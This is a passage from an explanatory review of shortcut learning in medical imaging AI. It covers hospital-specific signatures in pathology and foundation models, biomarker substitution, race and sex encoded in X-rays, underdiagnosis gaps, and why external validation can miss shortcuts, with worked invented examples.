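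Howard and colleagues applied both methods to 58 features, including mutations, survival and ancestry. The average AUC was 0.069 lower when whole hospitals were kept together. In ordinary cross-validation, networks predicted 56 of the features better than chance. With the stricter method, the AUC fell for 51 of these, and 20 were no longer predicted better than chance. Both methods used three folds, so the amount of training data is unlikely to explain the difference. The table shows some of the larger drops.

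| Feature | Cancer | AUC, ordinary folds | AUC, whole hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three years without progression | Squamous cell lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucus-producing tumour | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Most features that pathologists can see in the tissue, including tumour grade and the difference between ductal and lobular breast cancer, remained predictable under the stricter test, as did several mutations. Macenko normalization reduced the share of predictable features lost under this test from 35.7% to 17.5%, although networks could still identify the hospital.

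The University of Chicago allowed a more direct test of whether networks relied on hospital signatures, because it was the only hospital in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with ordinary folds wrongly assigned African ancestry to tiles from its patients of European ancestry more often than networks trained with each hospital's patients kept in a single fold. This would be expected if ordinary folds had led networks to link Chicago's slides with African ancestry, but only three of the 20 patients tested had European ancestry.

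Some of the drops may have other causes. Several genetic changes were rare, so their AUCs are imprecise, and Howard and colleagues acknowledge that chance may have contributed. The method can also hide a real biological link that occurs at only one hospital. In the colorectal data, which came from fewer hospitals, the program could not balance the folds well for seven features.

### Foundation models and their neighbours

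Since then, many researchers have stopped training pathology networks from scratch and instead use foundation models pretrained on large collections of unlabelled slides. These models convert each tile into a list of numbers called an embedding, and researchers train a small classifier on the embeddings. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that pretraining rewards a model for capturing any recurring pattern in the images, including staining.

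*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten such models on 2,000 TCGA patches covering five cancers and five medical centres. Using the models' embeddings of these patches, a simple classifier identified the medical centre with 93% to 99% accuracy but the type of cancer with only 69% to 83%.

The researchers then looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours, meaning the patches with the most similar embeddings. Their robustness index divides the number of neighbours with the same cancer by the number from the same centre. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1 (1.2). UNI2-h had 0.93 and Phikon-v2 had 0.74.

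De Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. When it was wrong, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. They limited this check to breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five centres, so about one in five misleading neighbours would be expected to come from the patch's own centre by chance. The share was higher for every model. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre.

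A trained classifier might learn to ignore the features that encode the hospital, which a nearest-neighbour classifier cannot do. The researchers found that a logistic regression tended to fail on the same patches as the nearest-neighbour classifier. This is only suggestive, since a patch with little useful tissue would be hard for both.

### The PathoROB benchmark

In 2025 Kömen and colleagues released PathoROB, a larger benchmark with a revised index. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), it contains three datasets with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. The revised index counts only two kinds of neighbour:

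index = same tissue, other hospital ÷ (same tissue, other hospital + other tissue, same hospital)

The revised index ranges from 0, where the hospital dominates, to 1, where biology does. Suppose a tumour tile has 11 near neighbours: eight tumour tiles from the same hospital, one tumour tile from another hospital, and two normal tiles from the same hospital. The revised index leaves out the eight tiles that match on both tissue type and hospital, so it is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 0.33. The earlier index counts those eight in both the numerator and the denominator, which moves it closer to 1, giving 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9.

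*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that Kömen and colleagues found values from 0.463 to 0.877 across 20 models. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust. Combining stain normalization with embedding correction did not eliminate the performance drops between centres.

Grisi and colleagues recalculated the index for 20 models on Camelyon, one of PathoROB's datasets, and found a much wider range, from 0.009 for Phikon to 0.842 for GenBio-PathFM. A network trained on ordinary photographs scored 0.561, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models, but was slightly less accurate than all of them at separating tumour from normal tissue. Training on slides had therefore improved the medical information in the embeddings, while often making the hospital's signature more prominent.

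These index values describe only some of the tiles. A tile counts only if it has at least one of the two relevant kinds of neighbour nearby, and on Camelyon just 10% to 46% did, depending on the model. Grisi and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that covers every tile. For each one, they find the average distance to the five nearest tiles of the same tissue from other hospitals (d₁) and to the five nearest tiles of other tissue from the same hospital (d₂):

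margin = (d₂ − d₁) ÷ (d₂ + d₁)

A negative margin means the hospital outweighs the tissue type. The share of tiles with a margin of zero or less ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L.

They then tested whether this affected diagnosis. They trained simple classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly linked, much as Zech and colleagues had done with pneumonia. Classifiers that used embeddings with lower margins lost more accuracy. The rank correlation between margin and retained accuracy was 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals in the training data, and 0.64 to 0.85 at other hospitals.

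Other tests have been more favourable. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, altered slides in 11 clinically realistic ways and found that 12 foundation models were more robust than older networks, though the largest models offered little further benefit. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a 2026 study of soft tissue tumours, varied staining and scanning under controlled conditions. It found encouraging robustness in UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining.

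These results don't contradict those of Grisi and colleagues. Changing the stain tests whether a classifier still works on unfamiliar colours, but a classifier can only learn colour as a shortcut if colour is linked to the diagnosis during training. A model could therefore do well on the stain test and still use the hospital to predict the diagnosis if the two were linked in its training data.

### Removing the hospital from the embedding

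Developers can also try to remove hospital information before training a classifier. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, left the foundation models unchanged and trained a small network, called a projection, to transform their embeddings. One classifier learned to identify the disease from the transformed embeddings, and another learned to identify the hospital. Adversarial training adjusted the projection to help the first classifier and hinder the second.

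With UNI, a widely used foundation model, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, while the AUC for distinguishing two types of breast cancer fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Results for ten other networks were similar, although for Phikon-v2 the hospital AUC fell only to 0.76.

The experiment used only 20 slides from each of four hospitals. Zhang also kept only patches that another foundation model had classified correctly with high confidence, which probably made the diagnosis easier. The test slides came from the same four hospitals as the training slides, so the study did not show that the projection improves performance at a new hospital.

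The projection may also have removed less information about the hospital than the low AUC suggests. That AUC seems to come from the classifier that the projection was trained against. A new classifier might identify the hospital more accurately, as a nonlinear one did with patients' sex in the X-ray study by Kim and colleagues.

De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove a hospital's influence without bias. Hospitals treat different patients, so features associated with the hospital may also be associated with the disease. Zhang reduced this problem by balancing diseases and hospitals, but in data like the early covid-19 collections, the same method would remove features of the disease along with those of the hospital.

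Another approach retrains the foundation model itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that this raised the average PathoROB index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, with many models reaching an index near 0.9. On the TCGA data, however, neighbouring embeddings became slightly less likely to share a biological class.

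### Mutations that occur together

A network can also rely on one property of a tumour when it is meant to detect another. Doctors use biomarkers, such as mutations in particular genes, to choose cancer treatments. Measuring them usually requires laboratory tests, and many groups have tried to predict them from ordinary stained slides instead.

*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) found that many biomarkers occur together, or with other features of the tumour, so a model trained to predict one biomarker may learn to recognize another biomarker or feature instead. For example, colorectal tumours with a mutation in the BRAF gene often also have microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of certain DNA errors. A model can therefore predict the BRAF mutation fairly well by recognizing tumours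 with MSI.

The researchers, led from the University of Warwick, analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. They tested models within subgroups, such as high-grade breast cancers or tumours with MSI. Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk “Shortcut Learning”* reports that accuracy fell substantially. The following invented group of 1,000 colorectal tumours shows why.

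| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 60 | 90 |
| No MSI | 40 | 810 |

A model that detects only MSI has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90 for the BRAF mutation, so its AUC is 0.75. Its AUC is 0.5 among the 150 tumours with MSI and also among the 850 without it, because it gives every tumour within each group the same score.

A model whose accuracy drops within a subgroup may still have learned something about the mutation itself. High-grade tumours may resemble one another, which would make real differences harder to detect, and smaller groups give less certain estimates. Still, the drops show that overall accuracy overstates how well the models tell similar tumours apart.

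The researchers also compared the models with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal a tumour looks. In some tasks, the models scored just over 80%, while grade alone scored around 75%. A hospital that already grades tumours would gain much less from such a model than the 80% suggests.

*Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* (2021) provides earlier evidence for this, concluding that its models had mainly learned known links between tissue features and biomarkers. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* (2026), a review of 110 studies, concludes more optimistically that routine slides contain molecular information. Both conclusions can be right, because a slide may show that a tumour belongs to a group in which a mutation is common without showing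 whether that tumour has the mutation.

Keeping all of a hospital's slides in either the training set or the test set does not expose this kind of substitution. In the study by Howard and colleagues, networks could still predict BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer at hospitals left out of training. That is evidence against a hospital shortcut, but the networks may have detected microsatellite instability (MSI), which can occur alongside BRAF mutations at every hospital. External validation can fail to detect the substitution for the same reason.

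### When a correlated cue is useful

Unlike a laboratory's stain, MSI is a property of the tumour and real evidence about BRAF. Whether a model may rely on it depends on the decision. In the invented group, a laboratory that could run only 150 BRAF tests would find 60 mutations by testing the tumours with MSI, but an average of only 15 by choosing tumours at random. If it tested the other 850 tumours later, it would still find the remaining 40 mutations.

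Using the same model to choose a drug aimed at BRAF mutations would be dangerous. It would flag 150 patients, 90 of them without the mutation, and 40 patients with the mutation would go untreated. Fayyaz Minhas, who led the research, says in the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning* that such tools should not replace molecular testing until evaluation standards are more robust.

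Even for sorting samples, the model is useful only if it adds to the information the laboratory already has. If every tumour has already had an MSI test, a model that only detects MSI adds nothing. It would also be no help in a drug trial that enrolled only patients with MSI, since it would give them all the same score.

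## Race, sex and age read from medical images, from 2021

Neural networks can also predict a patient's age, sex and race from medical images. Earlier studies had predicted age and sex, but radiologists generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. The preprint *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reported that networks could. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) presented the full results.

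### How well networks predict race

The study mainly used chest X-rays of about 209,000 patients from three American sources: MIMIC-CXR in Boston, CheXpert at Stanford, and Emory University in Atlanta. Networks identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out images from the same source and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from the other two. In smaller collections of other images, networks distinguished Black from White patients with AUCs of 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

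Gichoya and colleagues studied only Asian, Black and White patients. They left out smaller groups and Hispanic patients, whom the datasets recorded in different ways. Patients had reported their own race, which the researchers define as a social, political and legal construct. A high AUC therefore means that something in the images varies with the race patients reported, but it does not show whether the cause is anatomy, living conditions or the way staff took the picture. The study also cannot show that races are biological groups, because it did not measure genetic ancestry.

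The researchers tested several explanations by checking how well other information predicted race.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas clipped, to hide bone density | 0.94 to 0.96 |

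None of the first four predicted race nearly as well as the X-ray itself. Race was also about as easy to predict in patients whose X-rays showed no disease. But the body mass index test does not rule out body shape as an explanation, because the index is a single number and an X-ray shows where the fat and muscle are. The clipping may also have left some bone visible. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits the other results less well. Disease may have contributed more than the other tests suggest, or balancing the data may have left too few images for training.

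The researchers then degraded the X-rays. Networks still predicted race well from images filtered to keep only fine detail, even when the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases, one ninth of the picture was enough for almost the full AUC, and even images of 4 × 4 pixels gave results better than chance. But adding noise reduced the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring reduced it to 0.64–0.72.

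### Anatomy or acquisition

Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the signal for race because it was spread over the whole image. They doubted that it came from the equipment, since networks trained on images from one hospital or one type of machine still predicted race, and the predictions remained accurate at other hospitals.

Those results do not rule out signals from how the images were taken. Zech and colleagues had found that features identifying a hospital can also be spread across most of an X-ray. Even within one hospital, racial groups may differ in how often they have portable X-rays. If they differ in the same direction at several hospitals, a network could use signs of a portable X-ray, such as the view, to help predict race at all of them.

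Lotter tested this explanation in 2024 on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and found that view position and image processing influenced networks trained to predict race. Acquisition therefore explains part of the effect, but it may not be the only cause.

Other researchers have predicted race using only the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without their positions. Gichoya and colleagues found no usable signal in average pixel values, but the full set of counts contains more information than an average. Exposure settings, image processing and body tissue can all affect these counts, so this result does not settle the dispute.

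*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found signs of both causes in heart MRI. Networks distinguished Black from White patients very accurately, even after the researchers removed the heart from the images. They were less accurate on images cropped tightly around the heart. Heat maps highlighted fat under the skin, which is part of the patient's body, and image artifacts, which come from the scan. The mixture may differ in X-rays.

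### Testing whether disease models use race

Gichoya and colleagues also tested whether networks trained to detect disease contain information about patients' race. They froze such a network, replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to predict race. The new layer succeeded, and they warned that disease models might base decisions on race.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) showed that this test proves little about what a model uses. They repeated it on CheXpert with four networks, including some that could not have learned to recognize race from X-rays.

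| Frozen network | AUC for identifying Black patients |
|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.67 |

Features from a network never trained on X-rays worked as well as those from the disease detector. The new layer learns the task from these features, which need only preserve some of the information in the image.

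Glocker and colleagues next trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUC for disease barely changed, which suggests that explicit information about race and sex did not help. In the network's internal features, differences between racial groups ran in largely separate directions from differences between sick and healthy patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that disease models used race but could not exclude weak reliance. Scores for fluid around the lungs shifted slightly for Black patients.

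### The shortcut test

Inspecting features cannot show what would happen if a model encoded less about the patient. Brown and colleagues therefore changed the amount of encoded information and measured whether fairness changed with it. For age and fluid around the lungs, their test works as follows:

1. They give a disease network a second output that predicts age. Both outputs share the same internal features.
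2. During training, they adjust how the age output affects those features. A positive setting rewards the network for encoding age, a negative one penalizes it, and zero gives an ordinary disease model.
3. They train 125 models, using 25 settings and five random starts for each.
4. They freeze each model and train a new layer to predict age. A smaller average error means that the model encodes more about age. The possible range ran from about 6.4 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, for guessing the average age every time.
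5. They measure how much each model's errors vary with age.
6. They check whether the models that encode more about age are also less fair, leaving out any with an AUC below 0.8.

For step 5, they fit one curve to patients with the disease and another to patients without it. Each curve describes how the log odds of a positive result change per year of age. If the slopes are b₁ and b₂, then

unfairness = ½ (|b₁| + |b₂|)

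A value of 0 means neither error rate rises or falls steadily with age. A value of 0.02 corresponds to a performance difference of about 22% per decade, since e^(0.02 × 10) is about 1.22.

A negative correlation between age error and unfairness indicates a shortcut, because it means that models with more information about age are less fair. In the original data, patients with fluid were only three years older on average than the others, and the rank correlation was −0.22, small but statistically significant. It was −0.67 in the dataset where the researchers had strengthened the shortcut by widening the age gap. There was no significant correlation in the balanced dataset, where they had removed the shortcut's cause.

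The researchers also tested a skin model that was much less likely to detect acne in older patients. A shortcut seemed likely because acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than the others and the model encoded age strongly. But unfairness did not change significantly with the amount of age information (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07), although a weak shortcut remains possible. The model may instead have missed acne in older patients because it looks different in them, or because the model had too few older examples.

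For race, Brown and colleagues examined a model that detects an enlarged heart. Models that encoded more about race were less fair. The correlation was 0.47, which is positive here because they measured encoding by AUC instead of error. Some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original. This is better evidence of reliance than the frozen-network test, because the researchers deliberately varied the encoding. Their test still does not measure the size of the shortcut's effect, and penalizing a network for encoding race may also change other features that affect its errors.

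### Sick patients labelled healthy

Unequal errors matter most when a model labels sick patients as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and all three combined (707,626 images). They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with disease to whom the network gave the label "no finding".

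In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and those with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. The rate was also higher for women and younger patients in CheXpert and the combined data. In the NIH data, it was highest for men and for patients over 80, but the test set had very few patients over 80.

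Groups in which the networks missed more disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks selectively called these patients healthy, since random errors should have increased both kinds of mistake. But the same pattern appears if a network separates sick from healthy equally well in two groups and gives one group higher "no finding" scores, because a single threshold then produces a different balance of missed disease and false alarms in each group.

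Glocker and colleagues argue that differences between the test patients can produce such a shift. They set a threshold at which 20% of all patients with disease received a "no finding" result. For Black patients, the figure was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. When they resampled the test patients so that racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same prevalence of disease, the figures fell to 20% and 21%.

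The objection does not apply to every gap. After the same correction in CheXpert, among patients with fluid around the lungs, the network detected it in 72% of Black patients and 78% of White patients. A gap also still affects patients even when it can be explained. Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than the others. If a network treats youth as a sign of health, it will miss more sick Black patients in the hospital, even if the gap disappears in an age-matched test.

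Lotter's work suggests that differences in how X-rays are taken also contribute to the underdiagnosis gap. Suppose a network misses 10% of sick patients on portable X-rays and 30% on standing ones, whatever their race. If 80% of one group's sick patients and 40% of another's have portable X-rays, and the rest have standing ones, the network misses 14% of sick patients in the first group and 22% in the second. Lotter found that calibrating scores to correct for such technical differences, without using patients' race, reduced the gap.

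Biased labels can distort the gap in either direction. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had checked whether the labelling software worked equally well for all groups. Suppose 10 of the 100 patients it labels sick in one group are actually healthy. A network that correctly classifies those 10 as healthy and misses 18 of the other 90 appears to miss 28%, although its true miss rate is 20%. If doctors overlook disease more often in one group, the miss rate for that group appears too low, because the labels mark those sick patients as healthy, the network learns to reproduce those labels, and the test counts its mistakes as correct. Resampling cannot fix either problem, because it keeps the wrong labels.

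Newer models still show such gaps. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), the underdiagnosis rate of a model trained on images and text differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Disease is much more common at 80 than at 30, so the objections about prevalence apply here too. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) found that a foundation model's features separated patients by sex and race more clearly than those of a network trained on CheXpert, but this is evidence only that the features encode sex and race.

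### Corrections at a new hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether developers could remove such gaps and whether the improvement would hold elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels and grouping patients by age, race, sex, or sex and race together. Some models were trained in the ordinary way, while others were trained with more weight on neglected groups or with a penalty for encoding the patient's group.

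Among ordinary models, those that encoded more demographic information generally had larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. Yang and colleagues highlight correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 and conclude that the models used demographic shortcuts. The correlations support this conclusion but are weaker evidence than an intervention would provide, because the same cause could have made a model encode more about age and made its errors less equal across groups.

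Correction worked well at the original hospital. When ordinary models were used to detect an enlarged heart, the gap in the rate of missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 was about 20 percentage points. Several methods closed this gap with little change in AUC.

The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness transferred less reliably. In five of the 16 pairings of label and patient group, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the positive correlation was weak. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere ranged from 0.98 for fluid and age to −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

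A correction that balances errors at one hospital may not balance them at another, where the patients, equipment and labels differ. Yang and colleagues found that the models encoding the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, recommends that hospitals train models on their own patients if they have enough data. Smaller hospitals may not have enough, particularly for groups that make up a small share of their patients.

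### Whether to remove demographic information

The results from new hospitals are the best argument for removing demographic information. Brown and colleagues also found that penalizing the model for encoding age roughly halved unfairness in the dataset with the widened age gap and reduced accuracy only slightly. But in the original dataset, removing age information improved fairness slightly and reduced overall performance.

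A model that cannot use age or sex can perform worse, because both may carry real information about risk. Suppose a disease affects 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones, and a faint shadow on the X-ray triples the odds of disease in both groups. An older patient with the shadow then has a 43% risk, and a younger patient with it has a 14% risk. A model that cannot use age, trained on equal numbers of each group, estimates 30% for both patients, which is too low for the older one and too high for the younger one.

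At another hospital, the disease might be equally common in both groups, at 12.5%. There, a 30% risk would be correct for everyone with the shadow, and the model that uses age would be wrong for both groups. Whether removing age helps therefore depends on whether the link between age and the disease is the same where doctors will use the model.

Yang and colleagues also found that, among their corrected models for "no finding", those with more equal error rates tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. A doctor who reads the score as a probability could then be misled more often about one group than another, even though the model misses disease equally often in both.

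A model's use of race is harder to judge than its use of age. Brown and colleagues treat race as a social construct and consider any use of it likely to be a shortcut. But Gichoya and colleagues cite evidence that heart disease is more common among Black patients in the United States, so using race could improve predictions there on average. It could also lead a model to flag healthy Black patients as having an enlarged heart, and it would not help distinguish which Black patients are ill.

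Developers who try to remove information about race may not succeed. Gichoya and colleagues think this could be impossible because they found the signal throughout the image. *SHORTKIT-ML* notes that traces of a patient's group can persist in a model's features after developers remove the obvious ones.

Developers can instead keep the model unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that this requires reliable information about each patient's group, and self-reported race can vary with a person's age and circumstances. Combining race, sex, age and insurance also increases the number of thresholds, and some of the combined groups contain too few patients to set one accurately. If a model ranks patients less accurately in one group, equalizing both false positive and false negative rates may require deliberately making the model worse for another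 group.

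## The dispute over external validation, from 2020

External validation helped expose the shortcuts in pneumonia and covid-19 detectors, but it can miss a model's reliance on chest drains. Researchers disagree about how much a test at another hospital proves. Some want to replace external validation with repeated tests at each hospital that uses the model.

### How often performance falls

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies published between January 2015 and April 2021. The studies covered 86 algorithms, each tested on both internal and external data. Performance fell at least slightly for 70 of them (81%). The table gives the size of the changes in AUC, calculated from the percentages that Ridley reports in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

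| Change on external data | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Gain of 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Gain of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Smaller change in either direction | 40 |
| Loss of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Loss of 0.10 or more | 21 |

The external datasets were generally much smaller than the development datasets, so chance affected individual results. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and 42 algorithms lost at least 0.05 while only four gained that much. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the change. Their review is good evidence that performance usually falls, but it can't establish how often a shortcut was responsible.

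Yu and colleagues warn that a gain in performance on external data can also be misleading, because training data may have leaked into the test or the external patients may have been unrepresentative. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, mentions an external set of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples.

A newer review found smaller losses but has little data. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for studies published from 2022 to June 2025 and included only six, all of CT or MRI scans. The median drop in AUC was about 0.03, but only four of the six studies reported an AUC for both internal and external tests. The review's table also mislabels a study of the upper throat as one of prostate cancer. The review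 is too weak to show that newer models generalize better.

Reviews of single diseases report mixed results. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists an MRI model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at another hospital. It also lists a model based on movement or handwriting whose balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages not in its training data. Published results may also be better than typical ones. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies tested their models externally, and suggests that groups with stronger methods may be more inclined to do so.

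### Other reasons for a drop

A model that uses no shortcuts can still do worse at a new hospital. One reason is that the patients there may be more alike, which makes them harder to rank. A model that uses age can easily separate 30-year-olds from 80-year-olds, but age is little help in a clinic where everyone is about 70.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an external test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in the external data, which came from clinical trials whose patients were probably more alike. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the external figure to 0.68, so the mix of patients explains about a third of the drop. Researchers can check an image model in a similar way by comparing its performance across hospitals on cases of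 the same severity, for example only large pneumothoraces.

Hospitals may also label the same disease differently. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. A model that has learned one hospital's definition will appear to make mistakes at a hospital that uses another. To check whether this explains a drop in performance, the same readers can relabel images from both hospitals using one definition. If the drop disappears, the labels caused it. DeGrave and colleagues tried a partial version of this check on covid-19 X-rays, and the drop remained.

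A threshold that no longer fits affects results differently. If a new scanner raises every patient's score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but the old threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed cases. Resetting the threshold on local patients corrects this. Calibration can fail similarly, as it did for EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Its AUC in Britain and Ireland showed no steady decline between 2001 and 2011, but by the end of that period its average predicted risk was 7.6%, and 2.8% of patients died.

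The threshold doesn't explain every loss of specificity. In one study reviewed by Suleman and colleagues, a neck fracture detector's sensitivity barely changed in a group of older patients (from 85% to 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. A uniform rise in scores should also have raised sensitivity. More likely, the model was worse at distinguishing healthy spines from broken ones in these patients, perhaps because of age-related changes in the bones, poorer scans or a shortcut.

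Resetting the threshold may also hide a shortcut. Surgical ink raised the scores of many harmless moles but reduced the AUC only modestly. A clinic that marked every mole might therefore mistake the ink's effect for a badly chosen threshold.

Ruling out the other explanations also does not prove that the model relied on a shortcut, since researchers may not have thought of them all. Testing the model on a matched test set from the original hospital can provide better evidence. If the model relies on a cue, its AUC should fall there too, and the second hospital's labels, scanners and patients cannot cause that fall.

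### A shortcut that passes

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a pneumothorax and 900 without one, and a model detects only chest drains.

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 80 | 20 |
| No pneumothorax | 45 | 855 |

The model's sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95 (855 of 900), so its AUC is the average of the two, 0.875. Of the 125 patients with a drain, 64% have a pneumothorax, compared with 2.3% of the 875 without one. The model would also be perfectly calibrated if it assigned those risks to the two groups, but it would still miss all 20 patients with an untreated pneumothorax.

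Testing at more hospitals would produce the same figures if they all used drains in the same way. At every one of them, a model with an AUC of 0.85 that could recognize a collapsed lung with or without a drain would score lower than the drain detector.

If only 60 of the 100 patients with a pneumothorax at another hospital had drains, the AUC there would be 0.775. Evaluators would notice the drop of 0.10 but might attribute it to the scanner. The overall AUC does not reveal the problem at either kind of hospital, but the AUC among patients without drains does, because it is 0.5 at all of these hospitals, including the first.

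### Estimating external performance without external data

Developers often have no data from other hospitals. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a way to estimate external performance from the original data alone:

1. Train a model in the usual way and measure its AUC on held-out patients.
2. Scramble each patient's data. In an X-ray, this means moving every pixel to a random position. In an electrocardiogram (ECG), it means shuffling the readings within each lead, and in a text, the words and the letters within them.
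3. Train a new model of the same design on the scrambled data, with a fresh shuffle at each pass, and measure its AUC on scrambled held-out data.
4. Calculate the estimate:

estimated external AUC = internal AUC − scrambled AUC + 0.5

A scrambled X-ray is unreadable to doctors but still has the same number of pixels of each brightness. Ong Ly and colleagues assume that this information mostly reflects scanners and settings and will not help at another hospital, so they subtract whatever the model trained on scrambled images achieves above chance.

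They tested the method on 13 datasets with 207,487 patients. The tasks included finding diseases in chest X-rays, CT scans, ECGs and recordings of lung sounds, and predicting from discharge summaries which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives seven of the eleven comparisons. Some estimates differ from the formula's result by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Task | Internal AUC | Scrambled AUC | Estimate | Actual external AUC |
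|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Covid-19 on X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung scarring and inflammation on CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart disorders on ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Return to hospital | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

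Ong Ly and colleagues report that the estimates came within 4% of the external result on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel in that average. Individual errors ranged in size from 0.00 to 0.18 and averaged about 0.05 across the eleven comparisons. The internal AUC was off by about 0.17 on average, so the method was still clearly better overall, although it was no better than the internal AUC on three of the chest X-ray comparisons.

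The ECG result shows how the method can remove real signs of disease. One of the two disorders was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often produces larger voltages. Shuffling changes the order of the voltages but not their size, so the scrambled model could probably still detect some hypertrophy. On scrambled ECGs from another hospital, its AUC was 0.60, the highest of any scrambled model on external data.

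A high scrambled AUC also doesn't prove that the original model used the same information, because the scrambled model is trained separately. The same limitation applied to the networks trained on skin images with the lesion covered. Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that the method also misses cues that do not change the overall distribution of pixel values. A thin drain changes few pixels, so the scrambled AUC for the invented drain detector might be close to 0.5. The estimate would then be about 0.875, which would correctly predict the result at a similar hospital but would not reveal that the model misses every untreated patient.

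### A minimum standard or a myth

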